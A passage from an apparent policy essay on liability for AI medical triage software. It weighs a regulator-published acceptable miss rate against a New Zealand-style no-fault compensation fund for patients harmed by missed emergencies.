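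Unclear liability rules also lead careful companies to price for the worst case and some professionals to avoid useful tools, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A regulator could reduce the pressure to over-triage by publishing an acceptable cost ratio and miss rate. Courts could then hold developers liable for exceeding that rate rather than for every miss, but the woman would get no compensation if her system had stayed within it. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault and bars most lawsuits for compensation. A similar fund for triage software could pay her promptly, but it would give developers and hospitals little reason to prevent the next missed emergency unless each one's contributions rose with its record of misses.
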